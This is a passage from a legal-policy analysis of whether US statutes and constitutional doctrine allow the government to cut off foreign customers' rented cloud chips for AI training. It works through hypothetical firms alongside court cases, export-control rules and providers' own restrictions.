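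This supports the claim that companies can act faster than the government, but the bans came after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and they applied only to Anthropic's own services. Anthropic could also examine what the attackers had asked Claude to do, which a company renting out bare servers could not.

Providers' own restrictions don't always depend on misconduct by the customer. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China. Northgate Translation, which has a Shanghai parent, would lose access to Claude even though it had done nothing wrong and no government had ordered the cut-off.

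Nvidia has gone further with chip buyers. By June 2025 it had put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on its "no sell" list, according to a joint government statement in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The listing is weak evidence that companies police themselves, because the Commerce Department had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records.

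In the summer of 2026, Nvidia began telling cloud companies that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China to get new supply agreements. Sales staff delivered this condition verbally, according to a Financial Times story retold in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. CNBC instead described the limit as a refusal to sell to customers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies, but Reuters could not verify CNBC's report.

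Whether the test counts chips or revenue could decide whether a provider gets its chips. If Chinese customers rent 45% of a provider's chips and pay 20% more per chip than everyone else, they bring in about 49.5% of its revenue. The provider passes the test based on chips but narrowly fails the one based on revenue. It can't look up which test applies if the rule is unwritten.

Either limit also leaves large providers a lot of room. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers and pass the chip test, whereas the 2026 rule can require a licence at 758. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to be lenient. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, though CNA notes that this includes some sales in Taiwan and China.

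The strictest private limits came after the government acted. Once the 2026 rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to Leon, CNBC reported that chip sellers had begun refusing any cloud company that rents capacity to Chinese customers. This suggests that voluntary limits tighten when a legal threat backs them. It also gives opponents of new powers some of their best evidence, because the sellers went well beyond the law. They refuse to supply a cloud company that rents even one H100 to a Chinese customer, though that company is 757 chips short of the rule's threshold.

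## Does existing United States law authorise these restrictions?

A cloud company can close Ardósia's account under its own terms of service, but the government needs a statute to order the closure. The 2021 order's measures against hackers rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The 2026 remote access rule, with its headquarters test, rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An order to stop Ardósia's training run would have to rest on one of these statutes, and neither is well suited to it.

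### What IEEPA lets the President do

The central clause of IEEPA, enacted in 1977, allows the President to investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit transactions involving "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any ...". The person or the property must be subject to American jurisdiction. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

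An order against Delmar Hosting, the reseller behind the ransomware servers, easily meets these conditions. Delmar is a foreign company with a contract for American servers, "prohibit" is one of the verbs in the statute, and President Obama declared the 2015 emergency over hacking of this kind. IEEPA also lets the President act against whole countries, as successive presidents have done with Iran. The 2021 order's jurisdiction-wide bans therefore have a statutory basis, even though they would apply to customers who did nothing wrong.

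Two less familiar powers in IEEPA would suit Ardósia better than a ban. Since 2001 the President has been able to block property during an investigation, which resembles the temporary hold on suspicious workloads that Heim and colleagues suggested. The President can also require anyone to keep records and file reports on a covered transaction, before, during or after it. This gave the 2023 training reports a firmer legal basis than a cut-off would have had. But the President can use either power only if there is an emergency that covers the transaction.

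### Whether the cyber emergency covers a training run

The 2015 emergency concerns malicious cyber-enabled activities by people abroad, and Ardósia, with its flaw-finding model, has attacked nobody.

A government lawyer could argue that the President may use IEEPA "to deal with" a threat, and that dealing with hacking includes keeping good tools away from hackers. Treasury, for example, freezes a terrorist group's money before the group can spend it. The lawyer could also point to the 2023 AI order, in which President Biden used this same emergency to demand reports on models that might aid attacks. Courts rarely question a president's judgement about what counts as an emergency.

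Ardósia's lawyer would start with a different part of IEEPA, which allows emergency powers to be used only against the declared threat and requires a new declaration for action on "any new threat". The declared threat is hacking, and Ardósia's training run contributes to it only if the model turns out to be good at hacking, an attacker obtains the model, and the attacker uses it against the United States. The AI order is also a weak precedent, because it called only for reports and no court ever tested it.

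The US Court of International Trade held in May 2025, in the litigation over President Trump's tariffs, that tariffs on Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods did not "deal with" drug trafficking, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. The Supreme Court later decided the dispute on another ground, so this reading of the phrase is not settled. Withholding chips from Ardósia is more direct than a tariff, since it needs the chips to make the model. The government would have difficulty showing that Ardósia is part of the threat at all.

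Ardósia seems to have the better argument against a permanent ban. The government's position would be stronger if it wanted only a report or a short hold, and much stronger if officials had evidence that a known hacking group was waiting for the finished model.

### What a new emergency would change

The President could avoid much of this argument by declaring a new emergency over foreign development of dangerous AI models. Under the National Emergencies Act, he need only publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the powers he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it earlier by joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds majority in each house.

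In August 2023, President Biden similarly declared an emergency in Executive Order 14105, over advances by "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment. A president might try to use the same emergency to limit cloud rentals, since it does not depend on anyone having attacked the United States. But the order listed only China, with Hong Kong and Macau. It might support a limit on Northgate Translation, the Singapore company with a Shanghai parent, but it would not support one on a Portuguese start-up.

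A broader declaration could cover Ardósia. Ardósia's lawyers could object that the threat's source isn't substantially foreign, because the chips are in Virginia and American companies train many of the leading models. The government would answer that the developer and the likely attackers are abroad, and a court would probably accept that.

Heim and colleagues want their licensing scheme to cover American developers as well, but IEEPA may still not reach a training run that an American-owned company carries out for its own use, because the run involves no obvious foreign interest. IEEPA also would not directly bind a Malaysian company that rents out chips in its own data centre, because neither the company nor its building is ordinarily subject to American jurisdiction.

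### The exemption for informational materials

Congress added an exception to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The exception bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds.

The government lost in court because of this exception in 2020. President Trump had used IEEPA against the video app TikTok, and Commerce's list of prohibited transactions included app-store downloads, internet hosting and content delivery. The hosting ban is probably the closest thing to a cloud cut-off that judges have considered under this exception. Government lawyers argued that Commerce was restricting contracts between businesses, not videos.

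Two federal judges rejected this. In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the download ban in September 2020 and the other restrictions in December. In Pennsylvania, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked them in October, after three TikTok creators sued. Both relied heavily on the word "indirectly", since users could not exchange videos through an app that no company was allowed to host. These were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court decided the question because President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021. The TikTok ban that the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025 rested on a separate statute that Congress had passed for the purpose.

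A ban on one hacker's servers would probably survive this exception, but a ban on every account in a country is much more vulnerable to legal challenge because some of those accounts host newspapers and film libraries. The same is true of a measure against a reseller whose customers include legitimate publishers.

Ardósia could also invoke the exception, arguing that a trained model is a file of numbers and that stopping the run indirectly stops the export of that file to Lisbon. Treasury's sanctions regulations counter this argument by excluding material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that exclusion when it upheld the conviction of an engineer who had supplied chemical-process software to Iranian companies. But it did so partly by deferring to Treasury's reading of the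 statute, and the Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference. The 2011 ruling still stands, but a court elsewhere might decide differently, and none seems to have ruled on whether model parameters are informational materials.

### What the tariff ruling means for "regulate"

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in one clause of the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that to regulate something ordinarily means to control it by rule, not to tax it. None of the clause's other eight verbs refers to raising money. The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, which has shared its power over tariffs only explicitly and with limits. The clause also lets the President regulate exports, which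 the Constitution forbids taxing, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.

The ruling does little to weaken the legal authority for cloud cut-offs. A ban fits the statute's words "prohibit" and "prevent", and a cap on the number of chips is regulation in the ordinary sense. But if the President tried to charge Ardósia an extra 50 cents for each chip-hour, the charge would probably be unlawful even where an outright ban was lawful. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh criticised the ruling for creating a similar result for imports, where a president could block all of a country's goods but not charge a dollar on them.

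A very ambitious use of IEEPA could also be challenged under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. Three of the six justices in the majority in the case also relied on this doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. A licensing system for all large foreign training runs would therefore give a challenger an argument that closing one hacker's account would not.

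### Whether rented computing is property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers property, and a customer who rents computing power doesn't own the machines. In November 2024 the government lost a case over the meaning of "property" brought by six users of Tornado Cash, software that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds.

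In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. Part of Tornado Cash consisted of immutable smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can change or remove. The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned and that an owner can normally keep others out, but nobody could keep anyone from using these programs. The court also held that they were neither contracts nor services under Treasury's own definition of property. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

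A rented server is different on almost every point, since the provider owns it and can lock the customer out in seconds. The customer has a contract, stored files and perhaps a prepaid balance. These probably give it enough of an interest in property for IEEPA to apply, because in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003) another appeals court read "any interest" very broadly. The case is slightly harder if the provider turns the customer away at sign-up, before there is a contract. But IEEPA also covers the acquisition of property, and opening the account would give the customer a contract right, so the government would likely win.

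*Van Loon* could matter more after training. If Ardósia published its model and an American downloaded it, Ardósia might have no remaining interest in that copy, and the government would have much less basis for using IEEPA to restrict it. Supporters of early action can cite this possible legal limit as well as the difficulty of recalling copies.

### BIS's old advice on cloud services

ECRA, the export control statute, is permanent law and does not require an emergency declaration. But it mainly covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, meaning commodities, software and technology.

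In a letter answering a company's question, BIS (2009) advised that cloud services fall outside the export regulations. BIS also told the company that a provider had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

The 2009 letter had an exception. BIS warned that cloud services came under the rules on US persons' activities at the time if the provider knew the services would directly assist work on missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or a few similar subjects. ECRA now lets the government control equivalent activities, even when the US person ships nothing. So a provider in Virginia that knew a customer was training a model to help develop a biological weapon would need a licence even before any attack, whoever owned the customer.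 But the provider must have "knowledge" of the weapons work in the export-law sense, and general worry about Ardósia's model would not be enough.

The letter also gives BIS some support for its present position, because it shows that BIS believed in 2009 that it could attach a limit on remote use to a computer it had let out of the country. At the time, some computers left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them in person or remotely. BIS wrote that this restriction could continue to apply when a cloud provider used the computer, even though the provider's service was outside the regulations, unless nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

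BIS still attaches conditions to chip sales, including a customer-screening condition for sales to China that the Federal Register published in January 2026. According to BIS, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required some approved data-centre operators to get permission before training certain advanced models for companies headquartered outside a list of countries. These conditions are on firm legal ground because the company accepts them in return for chips that BIS could have denied it.

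### Whether a change of customer is a transfer

The 2026 rule goes further because it covers chips that left the United States without such a condition. BIS treats a data centre's switch from serving local banks to serving Northgate as a transfer. BIS's theory depends on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

This is a reasonable reading of the definition, which refers to use and does not mention movement. It also avoids claiming that renting is an export. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls.

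The objection is that the theory has no obvious limit. BIS defines the prohibited use partly by who receives the computing power. If that definition is legitimate, any change of customer can become a transfer, and BIS has acquired the power over cloud services that it told companies for years it didn't use. WilmerHale adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress needed to act first. Baker McKenzie likewise describes the bill as an express expansion of BIS's authority.

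A government lawyer might say that the lobbying alone would be weak evidence, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have. But together with the 2009 and 2014 advice, it makes BIS's present reading of the law look recent.

How well the theory works depends on the transaction. A new shipment of chips to Johor is an export or re-export, and BIS can clearly refuse a licence because of what the buyer will do with them. A switch from local banks to Northgate could plausibly count as a transfer. The rule is hardest to defend for existing customers. If the data centre was already renting 2,000 chips to Northgate before November 2026 and continues to do so, neither the end use nor the end user has changed. Yet the rule requires a licence, and WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition that licence would lift. This may explain why such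 data centres risk only future export restrictions under the rule, and not a penalty for an unlicensed transfer.

None of this helps against Ardósia, whose chips are in Virginia. Sending the finished model's weights to Lisbon would be an export, but the 2026 rule also removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight note. BIS would have to impose a new control, and by then Ardósia would have its model.

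### The claim that some past rentals were already illegal

BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal before the 2026 rule, under section 744.23(a)(3), the 2023 provision on chips "for an entity" from China or another listed country. BIS reads "for" to include "on behalf of", and bases its 50 percent test and its rule on indirect purchases on that reading. In the preamble to the 2026 rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS asserts that the provision "has never been limited" to shipments where the Chinese company was the recipient or end user.

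The claim is stronger when a Chinese company pays for the chips through a Malaysian front and uses all of them, since most people would agree that the chips are for that company. It is much harder to read a 50% threshold into the word "for". A supplier could not have worked out from the 2023 text that 51% was forbidden and 49% allowed.

BIS's conduct in 2023 also counts against reading the provision as already controlling rented access to the chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced the provision, invited public comments until 18 December. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, answered BIS's first question by recommending how the government should control this access. They treated the matter as undecided, which would be odd if the rule they were commenting on had just decided it.

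The confusion grew after BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which left some companies unsure how much of the 2023 provision still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), the May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries responded to that uncertainty. Lawyers writing after the 2026 rule also describe a gap in the earlier law. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to a gap that "allowed" foreign access, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the old rules "arguably" didn't prevent it. The BIS press release describes the new rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of shipments, which suggests they were not aligned before.

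Large penalties could depend on this. Suppose a supplier shipped 600 H100s to a small Malaysian data centre in 2024, knowing that Northgate would rent 400 of them. At $30,000 a chip, the shipment was worth $18 million, and a civil penalty under ECRA can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $36 million. The government usually has five years to bring a case, so the supplier could be penalised until 2029. If the supplier reported itself, as BIS advises, it would normally receive a lower penalty, but it would concede a point that it might win.

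The supplier's best defence is lack of fair notice. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of an old regulation, because the department had said nothing for decades and the reading would have made an industry liable for its past conduct. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) confirmed that an agency gets no deference on its own regulation if its reading creates unfair surprise. BIS was silent for only three years, but it had already published two statements that suggested the opposite reading. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, which seems an understatement. A court might well accept them for disguised purchases but reject them for a customer that merely rented 51% of a building.

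### How a court would get to decide

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, though they can still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since around the time Congress passed the statute. BIS would struggle to show that consistency for its reading of ECRA, because its best-known advice on cloud computing supports the opposite reading.

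But *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how people challenge them in court. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from that Act, so BIS did not have to propose the 2026 rule before issuing it, and a data centre can't bring an ordinary lawsuit claiming that the rule exceeds the statute.

A company can still argue in court that the agency exceeded its legal powers, but this claim is much harder to win than an ordinary challenge. After the Commerce Department put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List over alleged forced labour, the company argued that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) did not allow listings on that ground. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), an appeals court said that a challenger in this position must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition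 in the statute, and that the company had not done so. In a separate 2025 case, the Supreme Court compared this sort of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

The two standards could produce opposite results on the same text. If "change in end use" is ambiguous, a judge following *Loper Bright* would pick the better reading, and BIS might lose. Under the standard in *Changji Esquel*, the ambiguity would be enough for BIS to win. A company that BIS prosecutes or penalises has a better chance to argue about the statute's meaning, but it must first risk the penalty. Most companies will probably apply for a licence or drop the customer, so BIS's theory could go untested for years. Constitutional claims are still available despite ECRA's exemptions.

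Challenges to agency action under IEEPA are easier to bring. The TikTok plaintiffs and the Tornado Cash users sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, and both won. A customer who lost an account through a special measure could sue under the same Act.

No lawsuit against the 2026 rule had surfaced by early December 2026. The rule was a few weeks old, and the deadlines for comments and for existing customers' licences had not passed. Suppliers facing a demand over past shipments have the most to gain from a court ruling and may be the first to seek one.

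| Statute | What it clearly covers | What is disputed | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, under the 2015 cyber emergency | Bans and conditions on foreign customers tied to hacking; records and reports on their accounts | Reports on, holds on or bans of training by a customer with a clean record; country-wide bans that also stop publishers | A tax or levy on rented computing; limits on American-owned developers working for themselves |
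| IEEPA, under a new emergency over foreign AI development | Most dealings between American providers and the foreign developers that the declaration describes | Whether the threat is foreign enough; whether stopping a run indirectly restricts informational materials; whether a broad licensing system is a major question | The same as above |
| ECRA | Licences for chips sent abroad, with conditions on remote use; services by US persons who know they are assisting certain weapons work | Treating a change of customer as a transfer; licences for rentals that simply continue; penalties for rentals before November 2026 | A general power over remote access, including foreign customers' use of chips inside the United States |

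## What proof and what hearing is a suspected customer owed?

Suppose a court accepts that some statute lets officials stop Ardósia Labs, the Lisbon start-up, from training its flaw-finding model. Officials would still need to know how much they must prove, and whether Ardósia gets to answer before it loses its 8,000 chips. American courts have developed a fair amount of law on this in cases about frozen assets and blocked investments. Much of that law concerns people accused of past acts and is harder to apply to a company that officials only expect to cause harm.

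### Proving something that hasn't happened

Delmar Hosting, the reseller behind three ransomware campaigns, can dispute the server logs that officials use against it. Ardósia has no log to produce in its defense. It can describe its security and intended customers, which makes misuse look less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The harm also depends on what other people choose to do. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that Ardósia finishes the model, a 50% chance that it is then good at finding flaws, a 20% chance that an attacker gets hold of it and a 50% chance that the attacker uses it. The overall chance of harm is 4%. Somebody who trusts Ardósia to guard its model might put the chance of an attacker getting it at 2%, which lowers the total to 0.4%. A judge could accept every fact officials offered about Ardósia and still not know which estimate was better.

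Evidence for a forecast is also more likely to be secret than evidence of a past attack. The victim of an attack can hand over its own logs. A suspicion about Ardósia might come from an intercepted message, an informant or a classified test of a similar model, and Ardósia would have to answer the forecast without seeing the evidence behind it.

It is also unclear when the restriction should end. Delmar can remove its bad tenants, start answering complaints and ask for its account back, but Ardósia has no misconduct to correct. If its model seems too dangerous to train this year, the same argument will probably apply next year.

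American law sometimes restricts people because of what they might do. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets judges jail a dangerous defendant before trial. But prosecutors must first charge the defendant with a serious crime and then prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, at a hearing where the defendant has a lawyer and can question witnesses. Other rules limit how long the defendant waits for trial. An order against Ardósia might not require an alleged past act or have an end date. Losing rented chips is much less serious than losing one's liberty, though, so Ardósia couldn't expect all of the same protections.

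### Which customers can complain

The Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, but a foreign company may not be able to rely on it.

The U.S. Supreme Court stated this limit most broadly in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). Congress had required groups that took American money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution and sex trafficking. In 2013 the Court ruled that this requirement violated the free-speech rights of American groups. The groups then sought the same protection for affiliates incorporated in other countries, and lost 5–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations have separate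 rights even if they share a name and a logo.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the Court had never adopted such an absolute rule. In *Boumediene v. Bush*, the 2008 case about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the Court had made the Constitution's reach abroad depend on practical circumstances. He also thought the majority had decided more than it needed to, because the American groups had conceded that their affiliates had no free-speech rights of their own abroad. Lower courts must still follow the majority's ruling.

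A foreign organisation can acquire rights if it has strong enough connections to the United States. The leading case comes from the D.C. Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to government agencies. The Secretary of State had listed an Iranian opposition council as a terrorist organisation. The council had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed an interest in a small bank account. After reading the full record, including the classified part, the court found that the council had "substantial connections" with the country, but declined to say how substantial such connections must be.

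Judges have not settled on a test since. In *Rakhimov v. Gacki* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia contrasted the Iranian council with an Irish group that rented post-office boxes in the United States and used a bank account to send funds to Ireland, which was not enough of a connection. Gafur Rakhimov, whom Treasury accused of helping an international crime syndicate, had even less, since he could not point to any property in the United States or a single visit. The sanctions had shut him out of the American financial system, but the judge did not count that as a connection, because otherwise everybody on the sanctions list would have one. The same court also rejected the due-process claim of Bazzi, a Belgian citizen with no connections to the United States.

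Ardósia has more property in the United States than Rakhimov did. At $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day contract for 8,000 chips in Virginia is worth $34.56 million, and valid contracts count as property under the Fifth Amendment. The contract is worth far more than the Iranian council's small bank account, but the council also had an office in Washington. A court might well find a running contract of this size enough to entitle Ardósia to due process, but no case seems to have decided whether rented servers alone are enough.

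The government might instead order a provider to turn Ardósia away at sign-up. Ardósia would then have no contract or data in the United States, and probably no constitutional claim. Supporters of early action want officials to step in at about this point, when the customer has the fewest rights.

Even a valuable contract already in force may give a customer only weak protection. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about a blocked investment, the government argued that the buyer's property deserved no protection because the buyer knew the President might undo the purchase. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because the buyer's rights were complete under state law. But it distinguished an older case in which a company held its rights under a government licence that officials could revoke at any time. If Congress created a training licence on those terms, or if Ardósia's contract let the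 provider stop whenever officials asked, Ardósia's interest would look more like the revocable licence in the older case.

Ardósia could avoid much of this by setting up a Delaware subsidiary to rent the chips. An American company has constitutional rights whoever owns it. Under the Court's 2020 reasoning, the subsidiary couldn't assert its parent's rights, but it could assert its own if officials closed its account. Officials might reply that parent and subsidiary are one business, but that argument could extend the subsidiary's rights to the parent. The State Department had treated the Iranian council and a second group as a single organisation, and the D.C. Circuit held that the council's presence in Washington therefore counted for both.

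The cloud provider in Virginia has the clearest standing, and it would lose the $34.56 million. But it might value good relations with the Commerce Department more than this one contract, so Ardósia can't count on it to sue.

Foreign customers without constitutional rights can still challenge some decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Rakhimov did. Judges ask whether the agency had a rational basis for its decision, and in sanctions cases they defer heavily to the agency. Treasury may rely on news reports, hearsay, classified material and even its own press releases. Rakhimov received a copy of Treasury's memorandum with all nine paragraphs about his alleged work with the syndicate blacked out. The judge read the full version and upheld the listing.

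ECRA mostly closes this route for export controls. If Ardósia had no substantial connections with the United States and BIS refused it the licence required for its run, Ardósia could bring neither a due-process claim nor an ordinary challenge to the agency's reasoning.

### What notice and reply involve

For customers who do have constitutional rights, courts decide how much process is due using the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the customer stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and whether more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. In Ardósia's case, the risk of a mistake is high because officials are forecasting, but the government can answer that a longer hearing wouldn't make the forecast much better.

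In the Iranian council's case, the D.C. Circuit required the Secretary of State to give notice of a planned listing, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply. The Secretary had to do all this before the listing unless he or she could show a "particularized need" for secrecy. The court left the existing listings in place but sent them back to the Secretary so that the two groups could respond.

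*Ralls* extended these rules to a case about future risk. According to the National Law Review, Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, and its planned Oregon wind farms were near restricted US Navy airspace. It bought them in March 2012 without first asking for approval. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases, advised President Obama to block the deal. He did so that September, which did not require anyone to accuse Ralls of spying.

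The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence, even though the judges were unsure whether a reply would have changed the President's mind. The government's security interest justified withholding only the classified evidence. The government thought it was enough that Ralls had filed papers, given a presentation and answered officials' questions. But officials had never told Ralls what evidence worried them, so it had been guessing what to rebut.

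The case then went back to the district court, which ordered CFIUS to hand over its unclassified evidence, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Ralls received 3,487 pages in November 2014, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court ruled on Ralls's response to them.

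The 2024 draft cloud rule would probably fail this test for a customer with constitutional rights, because it doesn't guarantee the customer a chance to reply before the decision. Officials could defend delaying the reply in some cases. Halden Data, the invented hacker with accounts at three providers, would use a warning to wipe its servers. The justification is weaker for a company like Ardósia, which can't finish a three-month training run overnight, though a warning halfway through might lead it to copy the partly trained model to Lisbon.

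*Ralls* would help Ardósia much less in challenging the decision itself. The D.C. Circuit said it could not review the President's judgement that the wind farms threatened national security. It draws a similar line in terrorism cases, where judges check whether a group is foreign and engages in terrorist activity but leave the finding about the threat to the Secretary of State. If judges applied the same division to cloud accounts, they could check whether attackers used Delmar's servers, which is the central fact in its case. The central finding about Ardósia would be the threat, which judges could not review, so they could only make sure that it got its documents and had the chance to reply.

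FBME Bank's case shows how long an agency can take to get the procedure right. FBME held a Tanzanian licence but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014 Treasury's financial-crime unit found it to be a money-laundering concern under section 311, the banking law that much of the 2021 order copies. A year later the unit issued a rule barring FBME from correspondent accounts at American banks. Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the rule in August 2015, before it took effect, because he thought Treasury had probably failed to disclose enough of its unclassified evidence and to consider conditions milder than a ban.

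Treasury took the rule back, released more documents, invited new comments and issued the ban again in March 2016. In September the judge found that Treasury still hadn't properly answered FBME's criticism of its statistics on suspicious transactions. Treasury wrote a fuller answer, and he upheld the rule in April 2017. By then Cyprus had already withdrawn the licence of the branch that did most of the bank's business, so FBME's two wins in court hadn't saved the bank. A cloud customer might not get even those wins, because they depended on section 311's requirement to make a ban by regulation, which the 2024 draft doesn't copy.

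A court can also find the government's evidence too weak. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The department's two-page explanation relied on an award that a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's chief executive and on the company's plan to invest in 5G and AI, which have military uses.

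In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the department's listing of Xiaomi in March under the Administrative Procedure Act. The department's memo misquoted the statute, gave two facts and concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria, without explaining how the facts supported that conclusion. The judge also thought Xiaomi probably didn't meet the legal definition. On 11 May, the department agreed to remove the company, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi*.

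This is the best precedent for a company like Ardósia. If a plan to invest in AI doesn't show that a phone maker is affiliated with the Chinese military, then a plan to train a flaw-finding model doesn't show that a start-up works with hackers. But the result depended heavily on what the statute required the department to find. In July 2025 another judge of the same court upheld the listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, under a later and broader law. If the test were only whether Ardósia's use of the chips "could pose a serious risk", as in the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, a short memo might be enough.

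### Whether training a model is protected expression

Someone trying to stop an order against Ardósia might also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If training counts as expression, requiring a licence for it would resemble requiring authors to get permission before they write.

The best support for this comes from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that the source code was expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and too few deadlines. The full court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the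 rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but left open whether the government's security interests could justify the export rules.

A model's parameters are harder to defend as speech than source code is. No programmer writes them, and nobody can read them to learn how the model finds flaws. Ardósia's best reply is that the finished model produces text that people read, and that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by restricting the materials used to produce it. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983 for a similar reason. But it is uncertain whether even the text counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output is speech.

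The government would argue that it is restricting a machine's function, regardless of the machine's output. It could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because the state was acting against prostitution on the premises, not the sale of books. This reasoning fits an order against Delmar very well, since the government would be closing its account because of ransomware. It fits Ardósia less well, because the objection to its model is partly that people would get instructions from it for breaking into computers.

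In September 2020, after American users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sued, Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on the app, which included a ban on hosting it. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, and the judge found that the government had strong general concerns about China but little evidence that a complete ban on the app addressed them. The government could have taken a narrower step, such as keeping WeChat off official devices. The ruling was preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the underlying order in 2021.

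*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is now the more important precedent. Congress had required the video app's Chinese parent to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as neutral about what users said, and accepted that Congress could stop China from gathering data on 170 million Americans. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app that way, but the Court replied, in effect, that lawmakers may act on reasonable forecasts without complete proof.

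The Court's TikTok ruling considerably helps the case for a pre-emptive training restriction. But the Court was deferring to Congress, which had named TikTok in a statute after long debate, and the risk came from data the company already held. A Commerce Department official with doubts about one start-up could not claim quite the same deference.

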